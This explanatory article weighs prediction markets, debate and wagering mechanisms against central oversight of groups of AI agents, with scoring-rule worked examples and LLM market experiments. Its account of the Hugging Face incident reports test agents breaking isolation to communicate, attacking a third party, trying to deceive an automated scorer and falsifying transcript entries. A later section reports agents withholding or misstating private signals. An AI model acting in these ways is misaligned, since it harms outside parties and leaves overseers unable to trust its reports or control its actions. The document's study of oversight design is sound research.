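# Prediction markets, debate and adjudication as alternatives to centralised oversight of groups of AI agents

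## How groups of AI agents are overseen now

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, with software tools or with other agents. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one request and waits for the next, it plans, acts, looks at the result and acts again. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents partly by their working with only limited human oversight. Companies now run agents in groups as well as singly, and it is harder to say who checks a group's work and how.

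Oversight of groups of AI agents is usually centralised, meaning that one authority (a person, a team, a monitor or a coordinating model) sees the agents' work and decides what to accept and what to stop. Some researchers want to replace some or all of this oversight with mechanisms from economics and law. In a prediction market, agents trade on whether a claim will prove true, and the price serves as the group's estimate. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. In an adjudication scheme, one agent can dispute another's claim, and the loser forfeits a deposit. Each mechanism rewards agents for accurate reports or for exposing errors, so one overseer has less to check.

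### One workflow and its overseer

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give the example of four agents producing a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides the job and sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, a specialist in parsing documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in those figures. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. None of the four has the skills to produce the report alone. The arrangement also saves money, because a top model is too expensive for most routine steps and a cheaper specialist is good enough.

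Suppose Agent C reads a column of figures in thousands as millions. Agent D's code runs without errors on the wrong numbers, Agent A's summary reads well, and the finished report looks normal. A central overseer has several chances to catch the mistake. It can read the logs, which record each agent's steps and messages, require its approval before an agent takes certain actions, and compare the report with the filings. It can also halt the run.

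Commercial products work in much this way. Anthropic built Claude Code, its programming agent, to ask for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The overseer can also be another model. Gardhouse and her co-authors describe how Anthropic let an agent run a small office shop, which lost money, and then repeated the trial with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as chief executive. Results improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices, but at the offices of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Because the models and tools changed at the same time as the second agent was added, it is not known how much that agent contributed.

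### Volume, competence and responsibility

The most familiar strain on a human overseer is the volume of requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the requests it puts to them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic suspects that users approve out of habit. According to a second-hand account of Anthropic's test on the blog Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). The share that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

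Anthropic responded by making automated review the default on most of its plans, and says that it matched or beat manual review on every measure tested. That claim calls for some caution because Anthropic sells the product and ran the tests. Still, its remedy for overloaded human reviewers was an automated reviewer and involved no market or debate. OpenAI also uses automated monitoring for its internal programming agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this comparison leaves out any cases that both missed. It also worked after the fact, so a fast agent could finish a harmful action before anyone read about it. The volume of agent activity is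 therefore a poor argument by itself against central oversight, though the speed of agents is a better one.

Finding competent evaluators is harder than finding more evaluators. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how much human evaluators can review from what they can judge at all. According to the paper, once a system's abilities exceed the evaluator's, the evaluator cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one. A model trained on that evaluator's approval learns to win approval, whether or not its answers are correct. In the financial workflow, a manager with no training in statistics can see that Agent D produced a trend line but not whether the method suits the data. A stronger model could check the method, but somebody would then have to decide how far to trust that model.

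It can also be hard to decide who is responsible for a mistake. If the revenue figure is wrong, Agent C misread it, but Agent B may have fetched a poor copy of the filing, Agent D failed to notice an absurd jump, and Agent A accepted the result. Lawyers and ethicists call this the "problem of many hands", in which no single party seems responsible for an outcome because many contributed to it. Tomašev and colleagues cite this problem when they warn that central oversight of large groups of agents may not be possible, and they propose insulated markets for agents partly for that reason. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar fragmentation among companies. One firm supplies the model, another builds the agent, a third deploys it, and the European Union's AI Act assumes that the law can divide duties neatly among them.

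### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified from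 its models.

OpenAI had warnings before its agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the agents but decided that the test did not need to stop. The people who led the response to a further problem in early July did not know of the message board or understand what the exchanges meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's monitors, which read the reasoning that models write out as they work, were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring as of August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It had used the incident to improve its monitors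 by then, so the estimate may overstate how well the July version would have worked.

Two management failures preceded the attack, but they do not prove that central oversight cannot cope with groups of agents. OpenAI had a capable monitor but had not switched it on for these tests, and one team's knowledge did not reach another. OpenAI has responded with more central oversight. Monitoring is now compulsory for tests of this kind, and for the most severe alerts staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

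The investigation afterwards is better evidence that oversight is strained. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They could not read all of this themselves, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR reports that the reading agents made errors which the investigators did not catch for some time. The reading agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled the investigators. Roughly 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, though the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments.

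Many agents were also involved. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had at some point received work that led back to that one agent. Other agents objected on the message board, or left. Dividing the blame among 700 participants would be very difficult, and some observers think it is the wrong task. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that talk of "rogue" agents can hamper the inquiries that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) makes a related point about what it calls "delegated discretion". The agents were free to choose their course because OpenAI gave them that freedom,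 and OpenAI answers for the conditions in which they used it. On this view, tracing an act to an agent is useful only if the act can then be traced to a company.

### The claim for economic mechanisms

Gho and colleagues write that central oversight struggles to scale, whereas trade among agents can provide accountability and robustness without outside enforcement. Tomašev and colleagues make a weaker claim, in which markets are one layer of defence alongside continued monitoring and regulation. A mechanism that replaces an overseer has to reach correct results without anyone checking them, whereas one that assists an overseer only needs to direct the overseer's attention well.

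Both versions rely on a rule, which may be called an aggregation mechanism, that combines many agents' reports, trades or arguments into one answer and rewards the agents for their contributions. In the financial workflow, Agent A might ask five agents how likely it is that the revenue figure matches the filing, combine their answers into one probability, and later reward each agent according to how accurate its estimate was. A human overseer would then check only the figures the group doubted.

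*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a short economic model of a client paying an agent whose work it cannot observe. The agent has some ability θ and chooses an action *a*, which takes effort, meaning computing time and other expenses. The client sees only the result *Z*, which depends on θ, *a* and luck, so any payment has to be based on *Z*. This creates what economists call moral hazard, the danger that the agent will do something hidden that serves itself and not the client. For example, paying by the token gives an agent a reason to write at length. Well-chosen payments make the hidden action that suits the client also the one that suits the agent, so the client needs to watch the agent less.

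A scheme can reward an AI agent with money, a reward in training, credits, more weight for its next answer, or further work for the company that runs it. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given agent responds to any of these as the theory assumes. The Hugging Face incident is also a warning that agents may study and try to exploit any formula that sets their rewards. According to METR's reconstruction, the attack grew out of attempts to deceive an automated scorer, and the agents seem to have gone to Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

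The claim can be tested against four criteria, which a central overseer must also meet. Accountability means that someone can trace a bad outcome to the agents that caused it, and that those agents and the people or company behind them then face consequences. A system that records every trade but penalises nobody meets only the first requirement. Robustness means that the answers stay right when some participants lie, collude or share the same mistake. If five copies of one model misread the same column, for example, all five will vote for the wrong answer. Verifiability covers whether anyone can check the outcome that determines payment, how much checking costs, and how well the mechanism works if no one can check. Scale is how cost, delay and accuracy change as the number of agents and questions grows. A mechanism can do well on one criterion and badly on another, and accuracy on test questions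 with known answers is not enough to show that it meets any of the four.

### Paying for honest probabilities

A mechanism is incentive-compatible if, under stated assumptions, honest reporting is each participant's best strategy. The simplest example is a single forecaster paid by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which the forecaster expects to earn most by reporting the probability it actually believes. The best-known such rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the reported probability *r* and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

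Say that an agent has looked over Agent C's table and believes with probability 0.7 that the revenue figure is correct. Someone will later open the filing and see. If the agent reports 0.7, its penalty is 0.09 when the figure proves correct and 0.49 when it does not. The penalty it should expect is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, and the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Exaggeration costs it 0.04. In general, for a true belief *p*, the expected penalty is

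*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The report affects only the last term, which is smallest when *r* equals *p*.

Plausible-looking scoring formulas often don't give honest reports the highest average score. Suppose an agent reports a probability *r* that a figure is correct, and earns *r* if it is and 1 − *r* if it is not. If the true probability is 0.7 and the agent knows this, it earns 0.58 on average by reporting 0.7, 0.66 by reporting 0.9, and 0.70 by reporting 1, so the rule trains forecasters to overstate their confidence.

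The Brier score also rewards effort that nobody observes. An agent that reads the filing and learns the answer can expect a penalty of zero instead of 0.21, so it has reason to read whenever that reduction outweighs the effort.

These results assume that the forecaster cares only about its expected score and has no influence on the outcome it forecasts. A group of agents can easily break these assumptions. Suppose the checking agent's true estimate for Agent C's work is 0.7. Reporting 0.9 instead lowers its expected score by 0.04, so it gains by exaggerating if a favourable verdict brings it anything worth more than that. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the true estimate, so reporting 0.75 loses only 0.0025.

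Above all, someone has to open the filing, and if a person must do so for every figure, the overseer has saved no labour. The overseer can instead open one filing in twenty at random and multiply the penalty by twenty. This leaves each agent's expected penalty unchanged, provided that the agents cannot guess which filings it will open and can bear the larger losses. But the overseer cannot compute the Brier score where no filing exists, as with a forecast about the next decade or a judgment on whether a plan is wise.

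## Prediction markets with AI traders

The Brier score rewards each forecaster separately. If five agents report five probabilities for the revenue figure, somebody still has to combine them, and a plain average gives an agent that has read the filing no more weight than one that is guessing. A prediction market combines forecasts through trading. Its basic contract pays £1 if a statement proves true and nothing if it does not. If a contract on the revenue figure costs £0.60, an agent that puts the chance at 0.7 expects to gain 10p on every contract it buys, while an agent that puts it at 0.5 expects to gain 10p on every contract it sells. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. Trading stops when no agent sees a bet worth making, so the price at that point can be read as the group's probability.

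Economists disagree about how literally to take that reading. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews the dispute. Charles Manski showed that when traders hold different beliefs and are indifferent to risk, the price gives only a range for their average belief. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that under a standard model of risk aversion, the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by budget. Even under that model, a mistaken agent with a large budget moves the price more than a correct agent with a small one.

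A long wait for the answer also distorts prices. A trader who expects to gain 10p on a contract will buy it if the answer comes tomorrow, but may prefer a savings account if the answer is five years away. Maresca tested this with language models trading in simulated markets where he knew the true probability. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, but the agents committed just 17% of their wealth to the market. When Maresca paid interest on their holdings, the share rose to 62% and about 83% of the loss in accuracy disappeared. An overseer could avoid much of the problem by giving its agents credits that have no other use.

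Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for preferring a market to an overseer in 1945. He wrote that knowledge is scattered among individuals, and that prices combine it, whereas no central planner could collect it. Markets with human traders have a good record of combining knowledge. Iowa's election markets, for example, came closer to the result than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. But the argument applies only partly to AI agents. One company may run all four agents in the financial workflow and record everything they read and write. In that case, its overseer can collect their knowledge by reading the logs. The argument is stronger when the agents belong to different firms, or when they produce more text than anyone can read, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

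### Hanson's market maker

A market among five agents may see little trading, because each trade needs two agents that want opposite sides of the same bet, and an agent that knows the others are well informed has reason to refuse any bet they offer. Robin Hanson removed both obstacles with an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) builds this market maker from a proper scoring rule. The market opens with a published probability. Anyone who replaces it with a new one receives what the scoring rule awards to the new report and pays what the rule awards to the report they replaced. An agent expects a profit from moving the probability to its own true estimate, and gains and loses nothing if it leaves the probability alone.

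The usual version rests on the logarithmic score, which is a constant *b* times the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. In practice agents buy and sell shares and never need to see the score. Let *q*ᵢ be the number of shares outstanding that pay 1 if outcome *i* occurs. The market maker then uses a cost function

*C*(*q*) = *b* ln(Σᵢ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*))

and charges a trader the difference between its value after the trade and its value before. The price of outcome *i* is

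*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*)

These prices always add up to 1. The larger *b* is, the more shares it takes to move them.

In a market on a yes/no question with *b* = 100 and no shares outstanding, both prices are 0.5 and the cost function is 100 ln 2 = 69.3. An agent that believes the answer is yes with probability 0.8 buys yes shares until their price reaches 0.8, which takes 100 ln 4 = 138.6 shares. This raises the cost function to 100 ln 5 = 160.9, so the agent pays the difference, 91.6. If the answer is yes, its shares pay 138.6 and it gains 47.0. If the answer is no, the shares are worthless and it loses 91.6. Its expected profit is 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = 19.3. Its expected profit would be 16.7 if it stopped at 0.7 and 14.8 if it continued to 0.9, so it does best to stop at its true estimate.

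Suppose a second agent then opens the filing, finds that the answer is no, and trades the price back from 0.8 to 0.5. It earns 91.6 for that part of its trade, exactly what the first agent loses. The market thus pays agents to correct one another, with the money coming from whoever made the error.

The traders' gains and losses along the way cancel out, so the operator's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices of the true outcome. *LOPMM* (2026) restates the rule and shows that this loss is *b* times the logarithm of the ratio of the closing price to the opening price. For a market that opens with *n* equally priced outcomes, *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the maximum loss as *b* ln *n*. In the example this is 69.3, and the operator must be able to pay that much on every question it opens. Uneven opening prices raise the maximum. If the operator opens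 the yes price at 0.3 and the answer is yes, it can lose up to 120.4.

### Reading other traders' moves

Hanson's rule gives each agent a reason to move the price to its own estimate. For the market to combine what the agents know, each must also work out what earlier price moves reveal. Spyros Galanis, an economist at Durham University, tests this step in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026). He asks three traders whether a company's quarterly profits will exceed 1 million. The answer depends on whether sales exceed 1 million in country A, in country B and in country C. These three facts are independent, and each is equally likely to be true or false. In the easiest version, profits exceed 1 million if at least two of the facts are true, and each trader's private signal is the truth about one country.

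Suppose all three facts are true. Trader 1 knows that sales in A were good, so it needs good news from at least one of the other two countries. The probability of that is 0.75, and it moves the price to 0.75. If sales in A had been bad, it would have needed good news from both the others and would have moved the price to 0.25. Anyone who follows this reasoning can therefore infer trader 1's signal from the price. Trader 2 knows that sales in B were good, infers from the price that sales in A were good too, and moves the price to 1. Trader 3 has nothing to add. The price now reflects what all three traders know, although none of them disclosed a signal directly.

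A trader that looks ahead may hold back its private information, because a large trade earns money now but reveals information from which the trader could have profited later. Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov describe the strategic behaviour of informed traders as a key obstacle to getting private information into prices. However, Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that for a broad class of contracts, the price still converges to the value implied by the traders' pooled information as trading nears its end. This holds in every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing only its own strategy).

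Ostrovsky calls these contracts separable. A contract that pays 1 if two figures in the report are both right or both wrong is not separable. Suppose each figure was equally likely to be right or wrong before one agent checked the first and another checked the second. Whatever each agent found, it still puts the chance of payment at 0.5, because payment also depends on the figure it has not seen. The price stays at 0.5 and neither agent has a reason to trade, although together they know the answer. A contract is separable if this cannot happen whatever the traders' starting beliefs, so that while the answer remains open, at least one trader has information that puts its estimate above or below the price. A contract that pays in only one possible state of the world is always separable.

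The theorem applies only if the traders begin with the same probabilities, know what kind of information the others have, reason without error about one another's reasoning, and care at least a little about future profit. The market must also pay by a strictly proper scoring rule and allow unlimited rounds of trading. As with the Brier score, the guarantee fails if an agent has an outside reason to manipulate the result.

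Later theory has found weaknesses in relying on separable contracts. According to Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), a small change in what traders know can make a separable contract non-separable. As a remedy, they propose letting traders acquire more signals. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable contracts can also fail when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike betting on unknown odds. The closing price can then depend on the opening price, even though the operator set the opening price without any information. Their experiment with prediction markets supported this.

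### Galanis's experiment

Galanis used four versions of the profit question, which he calls information structures and ranks by the reasoning they require. In all four, the three traders together know enough to determine the answer and the contract is separable, so the theory predicts a correct price.

- **Easy:** at least two facts must be true, and all three are. This is the example above.
- **Medium:** all three facts must be true, but the one that trader 3 knows about is false. Trader 3 can settle the question alone.
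- **Hard:** all three facts must be true, and they are. Trader 1 should move the price to 0.25 and trader 2 to 0.5, from which trader 3 should infer that both had good news.
- **Very Hard:** exactly two facts must be true, and each trader knows about two countries but not the third. All three facts are true, so the answer is no.

The Very Hard structure is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see one another's dirty faces but not their own. Trader 3 knows that A and B are true and has to work out whether C is. Trader 1, who knows about B and C, sets the price at 0.5. This shows that B and C are not both false, since trader 1 would then have known that the answer was no and set the price at 0. Trader 2, who knows about A and C, leaves the price where it is. If C were false, trader 2 would have deduced that B was true, concluded that exactly two facts were true, and moved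 the price to 1. Because trader 2 left the price unchanged, C must be true. All three facts are therefore true, and trader 3 should move the price to 0.

Galanis ran the main experiment in January 2026 with eight language models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small open models, gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b. He formed twelve teams of three, eight with copies of a single model and four mixed. Each agent began with £1,000 of play money in a market with *b* = 100, and the three always traded in the same order. He varied the number of rounds (three, six or nine), the opening price (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7), whether agents could post public comments, and whether he prompted them to maximise profit in the current round or over all rounds. Combined with the four structures, these settings made 144 configurations. The experiment produced 1,772 markets, including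 a few added by a coding error. The prompts listed how far various trades would move the price, so the agents did not have to compute Hanson's formula.

Across all the markets, the median closing probability on the correct outcome was 0.91. It was almost 1 in the Easy and Medium structures, 0.73 in the Hard one and 0.5, no better than chance, in the Very Hard one. Human subjects have a similar limit. Most people in comparable laboratory games manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others think, and Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information. The models could describe the dirty-faces puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but none of the agents' messages showed any sign that they recognised it in the market.

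Some markets were far less accurate than the medians suggest. Galanis measured error as the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct outcome, which is 0 for a perfect price and 0.69 for a price of 0.5. The median error was 0.089 but the mean was 5.18, because a minority of markets closed with almost all the probability on the wrong answer. Teams with higher scores on an index of general ability had fewer of these extreme errors, although their typical market was no more accurate than other teams'.

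Public comments had no detectable effect on accuracy. The experiment was large enough that an effect of about 0.8 on the mean error would probably have been detected, which is small beside a standard deviation of nearly 12. Telling the agents to plan over all rounds had no detectable effect either, though in the Hard structure even a large improvement in the typical market would not have been detectable. Galanis also reports that duration had no effect, but this result is less secure. In the Hard structure, 26% of markets had extreme errors with three rounds, 12% with six and 18% with nine, and the benefit of six rounds becomes statistically significant if the markets are treated as independent of one another. The opening price mattered only in the Very Hard structure, where, oddly, the worst markets had even larger errors when the opening price had been closer to the truth.

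Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets in which the agents first read a summary of the earlier findings, including how difficult their market was, that the third trader usually earned most, and that public comments had not affected accuracy. This feedback did not measurably improve prices or profits. Since the summary offered no trading strategy, the result is weak evidence about agents that train on their own past trades.

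### Stronger models

In April 2026 Galanis repeated the test in 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using three single-model teams and one mixed team. He counted a market as correct if its closing price was within 0.1 of the truth, as confidently wrong if the price was more than 0.9 away, and as hedging if the price was near 0.5. The remaining markets fell between these categories.

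| Structure | Models | Correct | Confidently wrong | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | January | 68.5% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Easy | April | 80.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Medium | January | 69.3% | 15.2% | 4.6% |
| Medium | April | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard | January | 44.0% | 26.4% | 8.3% |
| Hard | April | 51.4% | 18.8% | 8.3% |
| Very Hard | January | 18.7% | 30.3% | 37.6% |
| Very Hard | April | 16.7% | 10.4% | 66.0% |

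The April models solved the Medium structure every time and made no confident errors in the Easy one. In the Very Hard structure they were correct no more often than earlier models, but two thirds of their markets stayed near 0.5, whereas weaker models had often committed to the wrong answer. Galanis concludes that greater capability replaces confident error with indecision. This fits the Very Hard structure better than the Hard one, where the April models were confidently wrong in 18.8% of markets, against 16.0% for the four most capable January teams. With 144 markets in each group, that difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that confident errors were disappearing. The April models date from early 2026, and later models may well do better.

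### What the agents kept to themselves

Each agent wrote a private note for its own later turns and, in half of the markets, a public comment. The private notes averaged 83.5 words and the comments 40. This gap is weak evidence of secrecy, because the prompt asked for a public explanation that the agent wanted everyone to know, which might be short anyway. Galanis therefore had one of the trading models, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or stated the opposite. By this measure, agents withheld or lied more in the three harder structures than in the Easy one. They also withheld or lied more after reading the summary of earlier results, which widened the length gap by about 15 words. The instruction to plan over all rounds had no reliable effect on how often they withheld or lied.

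In one market that Galanis reproduces, an agent withheld its signal without lying. Trader 1, in an Easy market with six rounds, knew that sales in country A were good. It commented publicly that high profits were much more likely than the price of 0.50 suggested, but attributed this to "my analysis" and never mentioned country A. The comment was true, but it gave the other two agents only information they could already see from Trader 1's purchase.

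Concealing information could be profitable while a trader still had trades to make, but the agents timed it poorly. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which match the three possible lengths of a market. In a six-round market, trader 1 makes its last trade in round 4 and trader 2 in round 5, so neither had anything to lose by being open at that point, yet they revealed little or no more on those turns. Trader 3 revealed more in round 6 of nine-round markets, when it still had a trade to come. Galanis takes this as evidence that the agents were responding to familiar round numbers rather than reasoning backwards from their own last trade.

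That should give an overseer little comfort, because the agents withheld information without being told to. The game rewarded each agent for its own profit, and a model that plans better would have the same incentive to withhold. The withholding may also explain why comments did not help. If all three agents had stated their signals honestly, any of them could have used the rule to work out the correct answer in every structure.

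### Using the price to oversee agents

That last point weakens the case for using a market instead of a central overseer. An overseer that received three honest reports would have answered every question correctly, including the Very Hard ones. Galanis did not make that comparison, because he wanted to know whether agents can infer information from trades. But his results suggest that an overseer that can ask the agents, or read their inputs, should do so before opening a market. A market is justified only if the agents would not answer honestly or there is too much information to collect.

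A market could still help an overseer decide what to check. Suppose the overseer accepts any closing price within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and examines the rest. On Galanis's figures for the April models, it would have examined 31% of the markets and accepted the wrong answer in 7%. With the January models, it would have examined almost the same share, 30%, but accepted the wrong answer in 19%. Stronger traders would therefore have greatly reduced the overseer's errors, but not the amount of checking. Galanis regards a price near 0.5 as unhelpful to anyone who reads prices to learn the truth, but an overseer that can investigate further can use it as a sign that the question needs checking.

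The errors that slip through are harder to deal with because they cluster in the difficult questions. All of the April models' confident prices were right in the Easy and Medium structures, but only 98 of 140 were right in the Hard and Very Hard structures. An overseer that sees a price of 0.97 cannot tell from the price alone whether the question was easy or hard. Galanis tested only one set of facts in each structure, so these figures are not error rates for questions in general. The less capable January teams drifted towards about 0.75 in both the Hard structure, where the answer was yes, and the Very Hard structure, where it was no. Their occasional success in the Hard structure therefore owed more to a habit of buying than to insight.

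Even a correct price can come from faulty trading. In the market quoted above, trader 1 put the probability at 0.75 but bought 534 shares, which drove the price from 0.5 to about 0.995. In its private note, it described the new price as "still below my true belief". Given its own probability of 0.75, the purchase had an expected loss of about £65, whereas stopping at a price of 0.75 would have had an expected gain of £13. The other two agents, who also had good news, then each bought 500 shares at almost £1.00 a share. The market closed on the right answer, but for a while its price was 0.995 only because an agent with a belief of 0.75 had bought too many shares. The price is guaranteed to equal the last trader's belief only if that trader acts on its belief correctly.

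The price also doesn't show the traders' reasons. A fall from 0.9 to 0.4 would show a manager that some agent doubts the revenue figure, but not that Agent C read thousands as millions, which the manager needs to know to fix the report. In the Very Hard structure, correct reasoning keeps the price at 0.5 for the first two rounds, even though the traders learn something from each move, so the price alone would not distinguish this market from an inactive one. An overseer would have to get the reasons from the agents' comments or logs, or from a market designed to collect evidence as well as bets.

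Hanson's rule precisely records who moved the price, when and by how much, which could help with accountability, but a loss in a single market doesn't prove bad work. In the Hard structure, trader 1 should set the price at 0.25, given what it knows. Because the answer turns out to be yes, it loses £64 on average for an honest trade. An informed and honest agent comes out ahead only over many markets. Profit also depended on the trading order. After adjustment for other factors, agents that traded first lost £58 on average, those that traded second lost £100, and those that traded third gained £20. A company that wanted to dismiss its least profitable agents would first need to rotate the order, because otherwise it might mainly be penalising agents for trading second.

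The agents traded with play money. They were told to maximise their payoff, but no later reward or penalty depended on how they traded. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether language models can do the reasoning that a market requires. It does not show how agents would trade if their training or next assignment depended on the result.

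## Wagers that set each model's weight

Traders in a prediction market have to infer what the others know from their trades, and Galanis's agents did this badly when the question was hard. A wagering mechanism doesn't require this inference. Each agent reports a probability once, without seeing the other answers, and wagers an amount on it. When the outcome is known, the accurate agents gain at the expense of the inaccurate ones. The operator can also weight the reports by the amounts wagered, so that an agent that wagers twice as much counts twice as much in the pooled forecast.

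Lambert, Langford and colleagues proposed the standard design, weighted-score wagering, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (2008). Let agent *i* report *p*ᵢ and wager *w*ᵢ, and let *s* be a proper scoring rule on which higher scores are better. If the outcome is *y*, the agent receives

*w*ᵢ × (*s*(*p*ᵢ, *y*) − wager-weighted average of all agents' scores)

The payments add up to zero, so the operator pays no subsidy. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than it staked. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, showed that the version using the Brier score is essentially the only one with a certain set of desirable properties, including that closer forecasts earn more and that an agent gains nothing by splitting its wager among false names.

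The average in this formula includes the agent's own score. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (2014), by Chen, Devanur and colleagues, gives an equivalent formula that separates it out. If the other agents stake *W*₋ᵢ in total, agent *i* receives

*w*ᵢ*W*₋ᵢ/(*w*ᵢ + *W*₋ᵢ) × (*s*(*p*ᵢ, *y*) − wager-weighted average of the others' scores)

The factor in front of the bracket grows with the agent's wager, so an agent that expects to beat the others should stake as much as the rules allow, and an agent that expects to do worse should stake nothing. Using these wagers as weights separates the agents that think they are above average from the rest, but it doesn't show how far above average they think they are.

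The same factor can also reward dishonesty, because it depends on what the others stake. Suppose an agent with no information puts the chance of yes at 0.5 and wagers 1. It knows that the others stake 3 in total when the answer is yes and only 1 when it is no, because they stake more when they have evidence for yes. The factor on its score is then 0.75 if the answer is yes and 0.5 if it is no, so its best report is 0.6 rather than 0.5. If the others stake 30 or 10 instead, its best report is 0.516. The guarantee of honesty covers only agents with "immutable" beliefs, those that would keep their own estimate whatever the others reported. Lambert and colleagues call the bias slight and show that it vanishes as each agent's share of the pool shrinks, but in a group of four models each share is large.

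An operator could instead set weights from each agent's past accuracy. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) points out that the usual algorithms for this don't reward honest reports, and fixes this by borrowing from weighted-score wagering. But a weight based on past results is the same for every question, regardless of how much the agent knows about it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open problem whether weighting agents by their best wagers could outperform equal weights, and notes that those wagers would have to reflect confidence.

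### WALLA's payout

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, offer a design with wagers of that kind. They call it WALLA, for advantage-aligned wagering mechanisms for LLM aggregation. Agent *i* receives

*w*ᵢ × (*s*(*p*ᵢ, *y*) − *b*₋ᵢ − *c* *w*ᵢ)

Here *b*₋ᵢ is a baseline score that the operator computes only from the reports and wagers of agents other than *i*. The constant *c* sets a charge that rises with the square of the wager.

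The agent's report now affects its payout only through its own score, multiplied by a wager the agent chose, so under the proper scoring rule it does best by reporting its true belief. This holds whatever the other agents do, even if their reports would change its mind, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

The charge discourages extreme wagers. If an agent wagers *w* and expects to beat the baseline by *A*, its expected payout is *wA* − *cw*², where *cw*² is the charge. The agent maximises this payout by wagering *A*/(2*c*), or nothing if *A* is negative. An agent with twice the expected advantage therefore stakes twice as much.

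Suppose three models judge whether the revenue figure matches the filing. Model 1 has read the filing and reports 0.9, model 2 has read a poor copy and reports 0.2, and model 3 has read nothing and reports 0.5. The score is 1 minus the Brier penalty and *c* is ½, as in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. Each model has learned that the others usually score about 0.80 on such questions.

| Model | Report | Expected score | Expected advantage | Wager | Payout if yes | Payout if no |
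|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.11 | +0.063 | −0.091 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.026 | +0.030 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

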